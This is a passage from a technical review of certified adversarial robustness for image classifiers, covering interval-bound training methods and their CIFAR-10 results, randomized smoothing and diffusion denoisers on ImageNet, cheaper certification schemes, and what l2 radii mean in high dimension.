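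The networks adapted more closely to the crude bound at the larger radius. On the CIFAR-10 network for 8/255, interval bounds alone proved an error of at most 68.44%, and a near-exact solver with up to ten minutes per image reduced this only to 67.96%. At 2/255, the solver reduced the bound from 55.88% to 49.98%. A large radius seems to force training to find a network whose interval bounds are almost exact, while a small radius is less restrictive.

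### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

A tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss, so it ought to be a better thing to train on. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, was an attempt to get this benefit at a reasonable cost:

1. Interval bounds give a range for every neuron inside the network.
2. A single backward pass with linear relaxations, as in CROWN, uses these ranges to compute a tighter bound on the final output.
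3. Training begins with the tighter bound and gradually gives more weight to the plain interval bound.

A later version bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each rival class separately. This divides the computation by the number of classes, which made the method practical for TinyImageNet's 200 classes.

The benefit depended on the radius. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retuned the main methods and compared them using the same network design and verifier. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP had a certified accuracy of 57.1% at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for plain IBP. At 8/255 it had 32.6%, compared with 35.3% for IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found a similar pattern when they used an automatic search to set the weight of the tighter bound at the end of training. The settings it found for the best certified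 accuracy had a high weight at 2/255 and a weight near zero at 8/255.

Training with other relaxations also produced worse networks than training with intervals. According to Mao and colleagues, Jovanović and colleagues (2022) traced this to the discontinuity and sensitivity of the loss.

A relaxation's lower bound, z ≥ αv, can be discontinuous in the weights because of how the slope α is chosen. A common rule sets α to 1 if v's range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. For a range from −2 to 2.01, α is 1 and the lower bound on z is −2. If a tiny change in the weights moves the range to −2.01 to 2, α becomes 0 and the lower bound jumps to 0. Training follows the gradient of the loss at the current weights, which doesn't reflect such jumps. Interval bounds don't require choosing a slope, and they give a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

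A loss is sensitive if it changes in a complicated way over one training step. The slope at the start of the step then poorly predicts the loss at the end. Tighter relaxations combine weights from many layers into each bound, so a small change in one layer can have large effects elsewhere.

If these properties are the cause, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca and colleagues averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights and found that this made training with tight relaxations workable. Their result supports the explanation, but it has not made tighter relaxations the better choice. Mao and colleagues still describe intervals as the most effective approximation for training.

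A second explanation, compatible with the first, is that training changes how loose the bounds are. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that interval bounds lose little tightness as they pass through networks trained on them, but lose more in networks trained in other ways. The looseness of a bound on an ordinary network would then be a poor measure of its usefulness for training.

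The forecast that Kohli and colleagues made in 2019 has proved partly right. Tighter enclosures improved verification, but the crudest enclosure has so far worked best in training.

### Losses that give up the upper bound

The error of interval bounds grows exponentially with the depth of the network. Training can limit this error only by making the network simpler, which reduces accuracy. Since about 2022, the most successful methods have trained on an estimate of the worst-case loss that lies between the loss an attack finds, which may be too low, and the loss interval bounds allow, which is usually too high.

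In the earlier example, the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, has a true maximum of 2 but an interval bound of 4.

SABR, from 2023, applies interval bounds to a small box inside the ball:

1. An attack searches the ball for the input with the highest loss.
2. The method centers a small box on this input, and moves the box inwards if part of it would lie outside the ball.
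3. Interval bounds for the small box give the training loss.

In the example, the attack might find x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 2. If the box has a fifth of the full radius, its center moves to x₁ = 0.8, and the box covers x₁ from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2. The input to each neuron is then at most 1.2, so the interval bound is 2.4 instead of 4.

TAPS, also from 2023, splits the network in two. Interval bounds carry the whole ball through the earlier layers and produce a box of possible values at the split. For each wrong class, a separate attack then searches this box for the values that make the later layers favor that class most. The interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and the attacks underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

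MTL-IBP, from 2024, is simpler. It adds up the two extreme losses with weights:

L = (1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (interval loss)

CC-IBP, from the same researchers, mixes the score differences and then computes the loss from the result. With α = 0.01, mixing the two values of y in the example gives 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.02, very close to the true value. Setting α to 0 gives pure adversarial training, and 1 gives pure IBP. De Palma considers this ability to cover the whole range crucial to the methods' performance.

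Wong and Kolter's method, IBP and CROWN-IBP all compute a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR, TAPS, STAPS, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP do not, so their estimates can be badly wrong and a low training loss doesn't prove that a network is robust. In the example, both neurons are inactive when x₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than x₂. The output is constant at 0 in this region, so an attack that starts there may have no gradient to follow. The mixture would then be 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, although the true maximum is 2.

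The certificates are still sound, because they don't depend on how the network got its weights. After training, a sound verifier checks the network on each test image from scratch, usually trying interval bounds first, then CROWN, then branch and bound. A bad estimate during training may reduce the number of images that can be certified, but it can't make a certificate false.

Plain IBP networks mostly need only a quick check to verify, while networks from the newer methods rely on branch and bound, which is slower, for many of their certificates. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for SABR. With a limit of 100 seconds, they needed 208 and 227 hours, and the comparison between methods did not change. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified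 quickly rather than keep raising time limits. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to certify each input to a system in real time.

The best settings for these methods differ greatly between the two radii. At 2/255, De Palma gave SABR's box 1% of the ball's radius and the interval loss in MTL-IBP a weight of 0.4%. At 8/255, the same settings were 70% and 50%. So the new methods are still close to plain IBP at the larger radius, but at the smaller one they are mostly adversarial training, adjusted slightly to make the network easier to verify.

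### Learning from networks that nobody can certify

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design trained with ordinary adversarial training. The teacher classifies more images correctly than certified networks do and usually resists attacks better, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about it. A verifier given 1,000 seconds per image certified none of the first ten images for the teachers that Melis and colleagues used.

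In De Palma's CC-Dist, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal values just before the last layer. The loss compares the teacher's values for the original image with a mixture of the student's values under attack and the interval bounds on them. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher only to train the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. A separate interval loss trains the student to be verifiable.

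The teacher must be robust, and the student must be trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues trained students without an interval loss to imitate the teacher only on unaltered images, accuracy under attack fell by more than 41 points at both radii.

De Palma trained six CIFAR-10 networks with CC-Dist and six with CC-IBP alone at each radius. At 2/255, CC-Dist's teacher raised average accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8% to 81.6% and average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, it raised accuracy on unaltered images by about one point, but certified accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.1%, well within the margin of error.

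Results like these depend heavily on training details. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist at 2/255 with their own teacher and settings and got 59.8% certified accuracy, almost five points below De Palma's figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might close much of this gap.

### Eight years of results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. The published figures come from the original papers or from later papers that cite them. The retuned figures come from Mao and colleagues.

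| Year | Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Triangle relaxation with random projections | 68.3 / 53.9 | – | 28.7 / 21.8 | – |
| 2018 | IBP | 70.2 / 50.0 | – | 49.5 / 32.0 | – |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 |
| 2021 | IBP with a shorter schedule | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 |
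| 2023 | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 |
| 2023 | TAPS | 75.1 / 61.6 | 74.4 / 61.3 | 49.8 / 35.1 | 50.0 / 35.3 |
| 2023 | STAPS | 79.8 / 63.0 | 77.1 / 64.2 | 52.8 / 34.7 | 51.5 / 35.1 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | – | 55.1 / 35.5 | – |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | – | 53.7 / 35.8 | – |

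At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by about 15 points between plain IBP in 2018 and AD-CERT in 2026, and accuracy on unaltered images also rose. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by three points in the first three years and by less than one point in the next five. De Palma's margins of error at this radius are about half a point, so the differences in certified accuracy among the methods since 2021 may be mostly noise. The newer methods did improve accuracy on unaltered images by about five points at this radius.

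The newer methods also look less impressive in the retuned columns. Mao and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had often judged a new method against old results obtained with a weaker verifier or poorer settings. Some code also mishandled batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer by their average over a batch of images. The averages sometimes changed partway through a training step. With better code and settings for every method, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.4 points to 8.4 at 2/255, and from 0.5 points to 0.1 at 8/255.

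Kaulen and colleagues objected that even this comparison was incomplete, because each method can be tuned to trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy and a single result shows only one trade-off. They therefore searched for the best trade-offs across the whole range, using 300 training runs per method and benchmark. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead, with SABR better at high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly better at high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all the methods gave similar results, and the old IBP and CROWN-IBP were best at higher ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at larger radii had stalled.

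Most of these figures are probably higher than the accuracy a user could expect on new images, because researchers usually chose their settings by looking at results on the test images. De Palma did this too and lists six earlier papers that did, including those by Gowal and colleagues and Mao and colleagues. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose the settings on a separate fifth of the training images, every method did worse on the test set at both radii. This bias affects old and new methods alike, so it doesn't explain the plateau.

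The other datasets show no single pattern. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, with certified accuracies of 98.5% at a radius of 0.1 and 94.0% at 0.3. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, certified accuracy was 19.8% with retuned IBP and 28.2% with AD-CERT. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and the same radius, it rose from 6.1% in 2018 to 14.0% with CC-Dist, which classified 28.2% of unaltered images correctly. Certified accuracy at small radii has therefore improved steadily even on harder datasets. But 14% on shrunken images, with changes of one brightness level, is far too low for practical use.

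### The gap to networks without proofs

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) puts the current record for empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, about twice the certified accuracy at 8/255, the radius researchers usually use for comparison. Training the record network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Only a small part of this gap comes from the failure of proofs. Melis and colleagues report enough figures for 8/255 to divide it up:

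- Their teacher, a seven-layer network with adversarial training, kept 42.0% accuracy under attack. The 32 points between this and the record reflect differences such as the size of the network, the amount of data and the training method.
- Their certified student, with the same seven layers, kept 36.7% under attack. Training for verifiability thus cost about five points of robustness.
- The verifier certified 35.8%. At most one point was therefore robustness that the verifier failed to prove.

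The drop in accuracy on unaltered images was larger, from 73.6% for the teacher to 53.7% for the student. At 2/255 the drop was smaller, from 88.7% to 79.2%, but the verifier left a larger share of the student's robustness unproved, with 68.4% of images surviving the attack and 65.1% certified.

The 74% and 36% results come from networks trained with very different amounts of computation, which matters when comparing them. De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks each took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, less than a hundredth of the record network's computation. It is unclear whether certified training could make good use of a hundred times more. Interval errors grow with depth, so researchers probably could not simply apply IBP to the largest networks.

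### Proposed causes of the plateau

One proposed cause is a basic limit of interval analysis. Mirman and colleagues (2022) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, interval bounds fail to prove some true property of its behaviour around those points. However, as *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes, Baader and colleagues (2020) proved that networks with interval certificates can approximate any continuous function. The theorems are compatible because Mirman and colleagues start with a network and find a property that interval bounds can't prove, whereas Baader and colleagues start with a function and construct a network to suit it. The second theorem doesn't guarantee that this network will be small or that training will find it.

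Neither theorem predicts a limit of 35% on CIFAR-10. The measurements also suggest that loose interval bounds directly cause few missed certificates at 8/255, since a near-exact solver could prove hardly more than IBP on networks trained with IBP. If interval analysis is responsible for the limit, it must be because it steers training towards networks that are simple enough for intervals to bound tightly but too simple for the task.

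Researchers call this second explanation over-regularization. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks have fewer active neurons than others, and argue that carefully reducing the restriction is crucial, particularly at large radii. Melis and colleagues tested the effect on TinyImageNet by gradually lowering the weight of the interval loss. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose throughout. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once the networks became too hard to verify.

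The gains at 2/255 fit this account well, because SABR and its successors were designed to relax the restriction. But at 8/255, doing so has barely improved certified accuracy, and the best settings still give the interval loss about half the weight. A likely reason is that a larger ball leaves more neurons undecided, so a network needs stronger regularization to remain verifiable. Over-regularization may therefore be real but unavoidable with interval bounds at this radius.

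De Palma suspects that the trouble lies in ReLU networks themselves, which "may have fundamental limitations in this regime". The main evidence is SortNet, a network with a different design that limits how far its output can move when the input changes. In 2022 it reached a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255, almost five points above any method in the table, so the task allows more than 35%. But the seven-layer ReLU teachers also kept 42% accuracy under attack, so ReLU networks of this size can probably be more robust than any that researchers have certified. The difficulty seems to be making them robust in a way that a verifier can confirm. SortNet's advantage is also limited to the larger radius, since at 2/255 it certified 56.9%, less than the newer ReLU methods.

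Poor tuning is the easiest explanation to test, and the evidence is against it. Kaulen and colleagues searched over many settings that earlier researchers had fixed by habit, and they improved most published results at 2/255. At 8/255 they often found networks with better ordinary accuracy, but seldom any with higher certified accuracy.

The remaining candidate explanation is the small scale of the experiments. Almost all of them use the same seven-layer network, which reaches only 42% accuracy under attack even when no proof is required. Since the certified student already reaches 36%, perfect certified training of that network might add about six points. Larger gains would need a better network or more data, and the jump from 42% to 74% without proofs suggests that both could help a great deal. However, Mao and colleagues report that training on interval bounds has worked better with wider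 networks than with deeper ones. Wider networks can also be harder to verify, and the verifier left a large share of images undecided for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

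## How much accuracy randomized smoothing certifies on ImageNet

Certified training works poorly on large networks because their bounds are hard to keep tight. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its certificate depends only on how the network classifies noisy copies of an image. In 2019 it was the only certified method shown to work on full-sized ImageNet photographs.

### The certified radius

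Let f be the *base classifier*, usually a neural network. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f is most likely to choose. Suppose f chooses class A with probability pA and every other class with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every input closer to the original, in ℓ2 distance, than

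R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.5 and the network labels 99% of noisy copies A, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If it labels only 80% of them A, the radius is 0.42. Doubling σ would double the radius if pA stayed the same, but pA usually falls because noisier images are harder to recognize.

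To prove the two-class case, suppose an attacker moves the image x by a distance d. All we know about f is that it labels noisy copies of x as A with probability pA. We therefore look for the classifier that fits this fact but labels noisy copies of the moved image as A least often.

1. A classifier is defined by its A-region, the set of inputs it labels A. Noise around x lands in this region with probability pA. In the worst case, noise around the moved image lands there as rarely as possible.
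2. Take any point, and let t be its distance from x measured along the attacker's direction. The move multiplies the probability density at that point by exp((2dt − d²)/2σ²). This factor grows with t and depends on nothing else about the point.
3. The worst A-region therefore contains the points with the smallest t, up to a cutoff that gives the region a total probability of pA. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's direction, so the worst classifier is linear. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ, which puts the cutoff at t = σΦ⁻¹(pA).
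4. After the move, the noise is centred on t = d. It falls below the cutoff with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which is more than one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, an attack of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes. An attack of length 1.16 could reduce A's share to half.

The classifier f could be the linear classifier in step 3, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA alone. Earlier proofs for the same kind of smoothing gave smaller radii. A neural network is unlikely to be this worst case, and its smoothed version may well be robust at a larger radius, but proving that would require information about the network beyond pA.

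### What sampling costs

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

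The second sample has to be fresh, because reusing the first would tend to overestimate the probability of a class that won the vote partly by luck. The procedure also sets pB to 1 − pA instead of estimating it, as if all the other votes went to a single rival class. With 1,000 classes, this can make the certified radius much smaller than the theorem allows. For example, if σ is 0.5, pA is 0.6 and the true pB is 0.1, the theorem allows a radius of 0.38, but the simplified formula gives 0.13.

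Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies. The classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with 10,000.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies get the same label, pA could still be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound on it with 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which corresponds to a radius of about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ, but reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 copies. Many later papers use 10,000 copies, which lowers the maximum radius to 3.2σ.

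Certifying a radius of 3 therefore requires σ close to 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the typical noise on each pixel is about as large as the whole range from black to white.

### The first results

Ordinary networks do badly on noisy images because they never see any in training. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on images with the same noise they later used for certification. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3.

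These figures come from three different classifiers. The one with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly and did best at radius 0.5, but it can't certify anything beyond 0.95. The one with σ = 0.5 labelled 57% correctly and did best at radius 1. Radius 3 required σ = 1, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. The paper's summary table also lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2, but this must be a slip, since that classifier can't certify anything beyond 1.9. Later papers usually report the best σ for each radius too, so a row of published results may describe several classifiers, while anyone deploying one has to choose a single σ.

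Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with the largest network released by Wong and Kolter's group, a small residual network trained and certified with the group's own method. They trained a base classifier of the same design for smoothing, and the smoothed classifier certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed the difference to over-regularization by the group's method, which tends to push many of a network's weights to exactly zero.

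Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, at 110 seconds each, would take more than 1,500 hours. Most papers therefore test on 1,000 images or fewer.

### Better base classifiers

The theorem holds however the base classifier is trained, so researchers could look for better classifiers without changing the proof. Hadi Salman, who also led the work on the convex relaxation barrier, published two influential attempts with other colleagues.

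The first, SmoothAdv (2019), used adversarial training. It searched for small changes to images that fooled the *smoothed* classifier, then trained the base network on noisy copies of the altered images. This raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at radius 3. Other methods trained networks to maximize the certified radius directly, as Cohen and colleagues had suggested, or combined the outputs of several networks on each noisy copy. By 2021 the best ensembles reached about 30% at radius 2 and 23% at radius 3.

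Salman's second method, denoised smoothing (2020), leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged. Each noisy copy goes through a *denoiser*, a network that tries to remove the noise, before it reaches the classifier. Together, the denoiser and classifier form the theorem's base classifier, so the certificate remains valid however badly the denoiser works. A company could in principle certify an image classifier it already had. But the first version certified only 33% accuracy at radius 0.5, well below the figure for networks trained on noise.

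The denoiser turned out to be the weak part. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. They combined a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a public classifier with 305 million, which labelled 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, without training either. Their only new step was to match the noise level in smoothing to the corresponding step in the diffusion process. On 1,000 ImageNet images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 points above the previous record.

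Two of their side experiments help to explain this result. A denoiser trained for many noise levels beat one trained for a single level, even at that level. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier got 72.3% right after the general denoiser and 60.1% after the specialized one. It was also better to run the diffusion model once than to run it step by step, as one does to generate a picture. A single pass gives a blurry image that mostly resembles the original, while the usual many-step process adds sharp details that may belong to a different object. (A more advanced many-step method without added randomness did better than a single pass, but it needed 35 passes for each noisy copy.)

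But at radius 3, the diffusion method certified only 13.1% accuracy, ten points below the best ensemble. Carlini and colleagues suspected that under very heavy noise, even a single denoising pass may produce features of the wrong class, which then cause the classifier to make mistakes.

### The best figures of 2025 and 2026

Two papers from 2025 improved on this at larger radii. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to do the work of both the denoiser and the classifier. They first trained it without labels to produce similar representations of two copies of an image, one slightly noisier than the other, then fine-tuned it to classify images. Its certified accuracy was 64.0% at radius 0.5 and 32.6% at radius 2.

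Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) appear to have the highest figures, 74% at radius 0.5 and 29% at radius 3, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They left the diffusion model unchanged and fine-tuned the classifier. For each training image, they drew random noise, changed it slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error after denoising, and trained on the result. However, they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the 95% margin of error is about nine points either way. Their lead over the 2022 result could easily be chance at radius 0.5 but is probably real at radius 3.

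The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at five ℓ2 radii. The figures for 2019 to 2022 come from Carlini and colleagues' comparison, except SmoothAdv's figure at radius 1, which comes from Lei and colleagues.

| Year | Base classifier | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Network trained on noisy images | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| 2019 | SmoothAdv | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 20 |
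| 2020 | Custom denoiser and ordinary classifier | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| 2021 | Early diffusion-type denoiser and ordinary classifier | 41 | 24 | 11 | – | – |
| 2021 | Ensemble trained for smoothing | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| 2022 | Public diffusion model and classifier | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| 2025 | Single network by Lei and colleagues | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |
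| 2025 | Diffusion model and classifier trained on worst-case noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| 2025 | Dual randomized smoothing | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

The last row describes a single system that handles all four radii, so it is stronger than it looks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025; ICLR 2026) addresses the need to choose one σ in advance. An easy image may still be classified correctly under strong noise and so get a large radius, while a difficult one needs weak noise to get any certificate at all. Choosing σ separately for each image would be best, but the original proof assumes that σ is the same everywhere. If it varied, an attacker might change the image just enough to change σ.

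Sun and colleagues proved that σ has to be constant only inside the certified ball. Their system uses one smoothed network to choose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and this choice has its own certified radius. A second smoothed network then classifies the image with the chosen σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two steps' radii, and their error probabilities add. On CIFAR-10, the extra step made certification about 60% slower.

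On ImageNet, the new method certified higher accuracy than Multiscale, an earlier method with a variable σ, at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. The improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% in the paper's abstract are relative, so at radius 0.5 certified accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.6%. At radius 2, Multiscale certified more, with 25.2% against 17.0%. The paper also reports results for the 2022 diffusion method with a fixed σ of 0.5, which certified more than the new method at the three smaller radii (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%). Varying σ therefore lowered certified accuracy by as much as four points at those radii, but it certified 17% of images at radius 2, where the fixed-σ method can't certify any.

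### Cheaper certificates

The move to diffusion models made certification slower. Lei and colleagues timed certification per ImageNet image on one modern graphics processor. The older networks trained on noise took 1 minute 20 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies, while the 2022 diffusion method took almost four minutes with only 10,000. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and votes over several attempts, took 52 minutes per image and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 61.0% to 64.6% in their tests.

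The simplest way to save time is to use a faster network and fewer copies. The smaller of Lei and colleagues' two main networks took 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and 53 seconds with 100,000, and the extra copies raised certified accuracy by at most one point at any radius up to 2.5. A program can also stop sampling once the answer is clear, or use fewer copies on easy images. Park and colleagues tested versions of both ideas on CIFAR-10, in cautious settings and with a limit of 10,000 copies. The two methods still used an average of 7,281 and 5,883 copies per image.

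Larger savings require a weaker, or at least different, guarantee. Park and colleagues trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how the vote over noisy copies would turn out. They then compared its predictions with real votes on held-out images and subtracted a safety margin from every later prediction. One pass through the surrogate replaces 10,000 passes over noisy copies. On TinyImageNet, the largest dataset they tried, the surrogate gave 27.4% of images a correct label and some positive radius, compared with 28.0% for full sampling. Because training the surrogate requires real votes, the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images.

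But these results use a confidence level of 75%, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 99.9%. More seriously, the guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and images altered by an attacker do not. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker might find an input for which it wrongly predicts a confident vote.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) addressed this problem in November. Its method, ProxC, uses a quick test that approves an image if the network is confident enough about one noisy copy of it. ProxC sets the confidence threshold by running the full certificate on a calibration set of a few hundred unlabelled images and measuring how often the quick test would approve images that the full certificate rejects. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future images will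 both have their predicted label changed by an attack and still pass the quick test. The guarantee requires only the original images to resemble the calibration set, and the attacker may then alter them within the radius.

To allow for the attacker, ProxC applies the smoothing theorem to the error rate. An attack of size σ can raise an error rate from 0.4% to 5%, so for a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the threshold must keep errors on the calibration images below 0.4%. This makes the test very strict. At a radius of 0.14, a ResNet-50's certified accuracy fell from 56.1% with full sampling to 48.5% with ProxC. At a radius of 0.5, it fell from 47.6% to 28.0%. At 0.75, the error limit would be about 0.08%, too low to establish with a few hundred images, and the paper gives no result for the standard version of the method.

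ProxC replaces 1,950 passes with one for the certificate, although finding the label still takes 50. Operators can also use it as a first check and run the full procedure only on images that it rejects. This certified the same share of images as full sampling, but at a radius of 0.14 it still took an average of 779 passes, compared with 1,950. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest ProxC for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as checking large datasets. The 5% error rate is an average and can be higher for particular classes, so an attacker who can choose which images to alter could concentrate on those classes.

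A third approach replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, treat the network as approximately linear around the image and calculate how the noise would spread the network's scores. They then draw random samples from an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, which takes almost no compute compared with running the network. They report that this reduces the compute needed for certification by a factor of almost ten and makes it up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, without any training on noise.

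The sampling step bounds pA for this approximation, however, and the theorem needs a bound for the real network. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical justification for the certificate, but the linear approximation is meant for small noise. On an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 194. It is hard to see how a network could be close to linear over such a distance, so these certificates deserve less trust than ones from direct sampling. (Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, the factor by which they can stretch distances, need only one pass and give an exact guarantee, but so far they certify less on ImageNet.)

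### How far better models raised certified accuracy

Cohen and colleagues claimed that randomized smoothing turns certified robustness into a supervised learning problem. If they are right, better models should produce better certificates without any new theory of attacks.

The history of diffusion denoisers is close to a direct test. In 2021 a researcher named Lee combined an early model of this type with smoothing and certified 41% at radius 0.5. A year later Carlini and colleagues got 71% with essentially the same idea. They thought the earlier attempt had probably failed because the diffusion models of the time weren't good enough. Nobody had built the new ones to resist attacks. (The classifier was also better, and had learned from more images than ImageNet contains.)

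The benefit shrank quickly as the radius grew. Compared with the 2019 results, the 2022 public models added 22 points at radius 0.5, 17 at radius 1, about 10 at radius 2 and only 1 at radius 3. By contrast, the best methods that trained networks specially for smoothing had added 8 points at radius 0.5 and 11 at radius 3 by 2022.

The likely reason is that a large radius requires very consistent votes. A radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 requires the network to give the same answer for about 98% of noisy copies, and the noise leaves most pictures easy to recognize. A radius of 3 with σ = 1 requires 99.87%, on images that are mostly noise. A model can classify ordinary photographs very well and still fall far short of that consistency. The number of copies also matters. With the 10,000 that Carlini and colleagues used, an image loses its certificate at radius 3 if more than three copies get a different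 label, while a test with 100,000 copies allows about 100. Their 13.1% is therefore somewhat too low for a fair comparison with the older methods.

Better training provided much of the certified accuracy that had been missing at large radii. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' tests, the public models certified 13% at radius 3. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the classifier on noised and denoised images raised this to 22%. Training on worst-case noise, an idea borrowed from adversarial training, added a final seven points. Larger networks also helped, mostly beyond the smallest radius. When Lei and colleagues deepened their network, certified accuracy rose by one point at radius 0.5 and by about five at radii 1, 1.5 and 2, and they saw no sign of a plateau.

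The claim has therefore held up well on ImageNet, if "supervised learning" means learning to classify very noisy images. Progress in classifying ordinary photographs improved certificates at radius 0.5 almost automatically, but it did very little at radius 3 until someone trained models on noisy images. All of these gains are in ℓ2 distance, and the ℓ∞ radii they imply are tiny.

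## Why smoothing radii mean little in high dimension

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give comparable guarantees for other norms. But smoothing's main results on ImageNet are for ℓ2 distance, and an ℓ2 radius that seems large guarantees very little against an attacker who can change every pixel.

### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii

If an attacker changes each of an image's d numbers by ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R therefore has radius R/√d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, whose square root is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so if the network reads such files at this size, the ℓ∞ ball contains no image other than the original.

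The table gives the ℓ2 length of a change of the same size in every pixel.

| Change in every pixel | CIFAR-10 (3,072 numbers) | ImageNet (150,528 numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 0.22 | 1.5 |
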